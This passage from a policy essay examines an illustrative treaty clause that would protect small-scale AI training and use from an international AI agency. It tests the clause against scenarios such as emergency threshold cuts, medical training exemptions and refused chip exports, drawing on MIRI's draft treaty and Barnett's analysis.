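> 2. The Agency and the Parties shall use this Agreement, and information obtained under it, only to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Each measure shall name the provision that expressly authorises it. A Party that refuses to export AI chips to another Party shall state within 30 days whether it relies on this Agreement.
>
> 3. The Agency may reduce the protection in paragraph 1 for a Party only with that Party's written consent.
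>
> 4. If specific evidence shows that a model or training method could cause catastrophic harm, the Agency may suspend paragraph 1 for that model or method. The suspension ends after 30 days unless the panel in paragraph 5 confirms the evidence, and after 180 days in any case.
>
> 5. A Party may complain about a measure, for itself or for anyone in its territory, to a panel of five experts independent of governments, the Agency and AI companies. The panel shall decide within 30 days, and its decision binds the Agency and the Parties. If the panel misses the deadline, a measure against an activity protected by paragraph 1 lapses, and any other measure stands.

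Paragraph 1 sets a protected floor, an amount of activity that the Agency must leave alone whatever the user's purpose. Inspectors in a cloud company's data centre can still see small users, because they must be able to tell a small run from a large one, but the paragraph limits what they may ask.

The second paragraph is based on the CWC's rule against using the treaty as a pretext, but it names the Agency as well as the parties and replaces "permitted" with "expressly authorises". The third paragraph requires the kind of new consent that the IAEA needed for the Additional Protocol.

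If the panel misses its deadline, users win in cases below the floor and the Agency wins in cases above it, because a mistake above the floor could do more harm. The parties could choose panel members by lot from a list they had approved in advance, so that no government could pick the judges for its own case.

### An emergency cut in the threshold

Suppose researchers publish a way to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in about a week. The same day, the head of the Agency lowers the limit on unmonitored training from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP for everyone.

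The web version of MIRI's draft would allow this, and six votes could later make it permanent. Under the illustrative clause, the cut would be too broad. The Agency could suspend protection only for the published method, so a university training a small model with older methods could continue. The Agency must be able to act before the panel rules, because no panel could hear the evidence within a week.

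The clause would work less well if the new method were useful for everything. For instance, nearly every project might soon use a better way of preparing training data, and suspending its use would then suspend almost all training. The panel could check the evidence of danger but would have no narrower measure to offer.

After 180 days, each party would have to decide whether to accept a lower floor. A government that refused could let its developers keep using the method. When a country refuses the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors see less of that country. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one dangerous model anywhere threatens every country, so a single refusal could defeat the treaty. The UN Security Council could override the clause and order a wider cut, but any permanent member could veto that.

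The clause would therefore stop an agency from using one emergency to gain lasting power over small developers. But it would do so by letting a single government prolong a real emergency. This is a serious defect and the main reason to reconsider the consent rule.

### Rules for running existing models

MIRI's draft mainly restricts training and lets people keep running the models they have. Barnett explains that this could change if somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. The Agency would then have to look for prohibited uses of the dangerous model, or verify that chips ran only approved models, even at small sites. Under a list of approved models, ordinary users could no longer run a model until the Agency had cleared it.

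Paragraph 1 would forbid such a list. The Agency could suspend protection for the dangerous model by name, without affecting a hospital that uses a different one. It also could not shut down a cooperative data centre just because the Agency's monitoring tools were too weak to tell training models from running them. MIRI's draft puts that risk on the operator. The clause would shift it to the Agency, which would then need inspectors on site until its tools improved.

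This arrangement could work in large data centres, because the inspectors would already be there, but it would probably fail elsewhere. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring could run such a model. If the Agency obeyed the clause, it could inspect a small site only with specific evidence that the dangerous model was there, so it would miss many copies. To find most of them, it would have to search thousands of sites that were doing nothing wrong.

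No wording of the clause solves this. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training such a model, since controlling its use would cost far more. This is a safety argument, but it also matters to ordinary users, because a strict ban on the largest training runs would give the Agency less reason to interfere with everyone else's use of AI, provided the ban came before anyone trained such a model.

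### A huge training run for medicine

A government announces a training run of 10^26 FLOP on medical records and research papers. It says that the model will discover drugs and that people would die if the work were stopped.

The run is 10,000 times larger than the protected floor, so paragraph 1 does not apply and nobody has to decide whether the government is sincere. The government would also have a weak case under paragraph 2, because the treaty's purpose is to prevent very large training runs. A clause that protected "peaceful uses of AI" would have given the government a respectable argument and probably led to years of debate.

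The exemptions in the web version could revive that argument. They allow the council to approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for medical technology, and governments would be tempted to approve an ally's medical project and refuse a rival's, much as they have with enrichment. A better rule would define the exemption by features that inspectors can check. A model trained only on protein structures, with no general text or computer code, is much less likely to acquire dangerous general abilities than one trained on the whole medical literature. The Agency could also test smaller models built in the same way before approving the full run.

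Under the clause, some harmless and valuable projects would still have to wait. Their sponsors could complain if the Agency treated similar projects differently, but the panel would have no grounds to order approval. The run would be stopped because of the compute it would use, since nobody could yet show that it was safe, and people with the disease in question could reasonably resent that.

### Chips refused to a compliant party

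A country that has passed every inspection orders 500 advanced chips for its weather service, to be installed in a declared facility. The exporting government refuses a licence.

Both of MIRI's versions contain a presumption that the agency will approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to outsiders. The presumption of approval helps a buyer only when the agency is the obstacle, because it does not require an exporting government to license the sale under its own law.

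The illustrative clause does slightly better, because the exporter must state whether it relies on the treaty. If it does, it must name the provision that authorises the refusal, and the buyer can take the case to the panel. A buyer with a clean inspection record would have a good chance of winning. If the exporter says it is applying its own export law for its own reasons, the buyer has no remedy. Most buyers should expect this answer, since the United States already restricts chips under national law.

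Barnett recommends a policy that could make such refusals more common. Governments would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage these buyers to rent computing power remotely, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres where they are easier to track. The security case is sound, and renting is cheaper for many users. But a weather service that rents from abroad can suddenly lose access if relations between the two governments worsen.

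To close the gap, the clause would have to require specific evidence about the buyer before a party could refuse chips for a declared and inspected facility. The main exporters would probably reject that requirement. A drafter who expects them to should keep the duty to state a legal basis for each refusal, which is a small burden on exporters and would at least show how often they refuse for reasons unconnected with the treaty.

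### A floor that stays fixed or one that moves

People who worry most about AI will object that a firm floor becomes unsafe as the technology changes. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that such agreements must adapt to technological change. Getting states to agree to new terms can be slow. The IAEA's Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. In that time, algorithms that improved threefold a year would become about 700 times as efficient, or a million times as efficient at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate of improvement.

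On those numbers, a permanent floor at 10^22 FLOP is indefensible if a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train in 2025 is dangerous. MIRI may have drawn its line too low, in which case the same problem would arise later.

The opposite objection is that a floor protects nobody if the Agency can lower it. A company will not build a business on a freedom that six governments can remove, and a state has little reason to open its data centres in return for such a freedom. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the European Commission's power to update those in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. But the European Parliament and the member states can object to such an update, and a court can annul it. A new international agency would face no such checks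 unless its treaty created them.

Both objections hold in the extreme case, but a schedule agreed in advance would partly answer each. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The panel could measure this drop in compute once a year with a fixed set of tests. The floor would then fall in the same proportion, but by no more than a factor of ten in any year, and never below 10^21 FLOP without fresh consent. Governments would accept these rules when they joined, so no single government could later block a reduction, and the Agency could not make a larger one than the rules allow.

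At 10^21 FLOP, a small company could still fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model without permission. The lower floor would also gain time, but only about one year if efficiency improves tenfold annually, or two if it improves threefold. Measuring efficiency would cause disputes. Developers can train models to do well on particular tests, which would make efficiency seem to improve faster than it has, so the panel would have to keep some of its tests secret.

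MIRI would rather slow the erosion by restricting research. If nobody may develop more efficient training methods, a fixed floor stays safe for longer. But this would restrict people who study small models in order to protect people who train them. The restriction in the web version covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes the development, deployment "or use" of AI more efficient. An engineer who found a way to run a hospital's language model on half as many chips might be doing restricted research. The web version also bars parties from teaching or publishing any research the agency decides to ban.

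Governments may have to limit some research if they want a compute threshold to last. A drafter who accepts such limits should move the November version's protection for application research into paragraph 1 of the clause. The Agency would then need each party's consent to redefine medical or climate research as restricted.

Even with a schedule and research limits, the floor might not last long. If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, by mid-2028 one H100 could train a model in about a month that matches what 10^24 FLOP produced in 2025. If such a model were truly dangerous, the Agency could not prevent the training run while leaving single chips alone. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough. The parties would then have to choose between far more intrusive inspection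 and accepting the risk. They would at least have to make that choice by consent, because under the clause the Agency could not extend its inspections to every small office and laboratory on its own authority.
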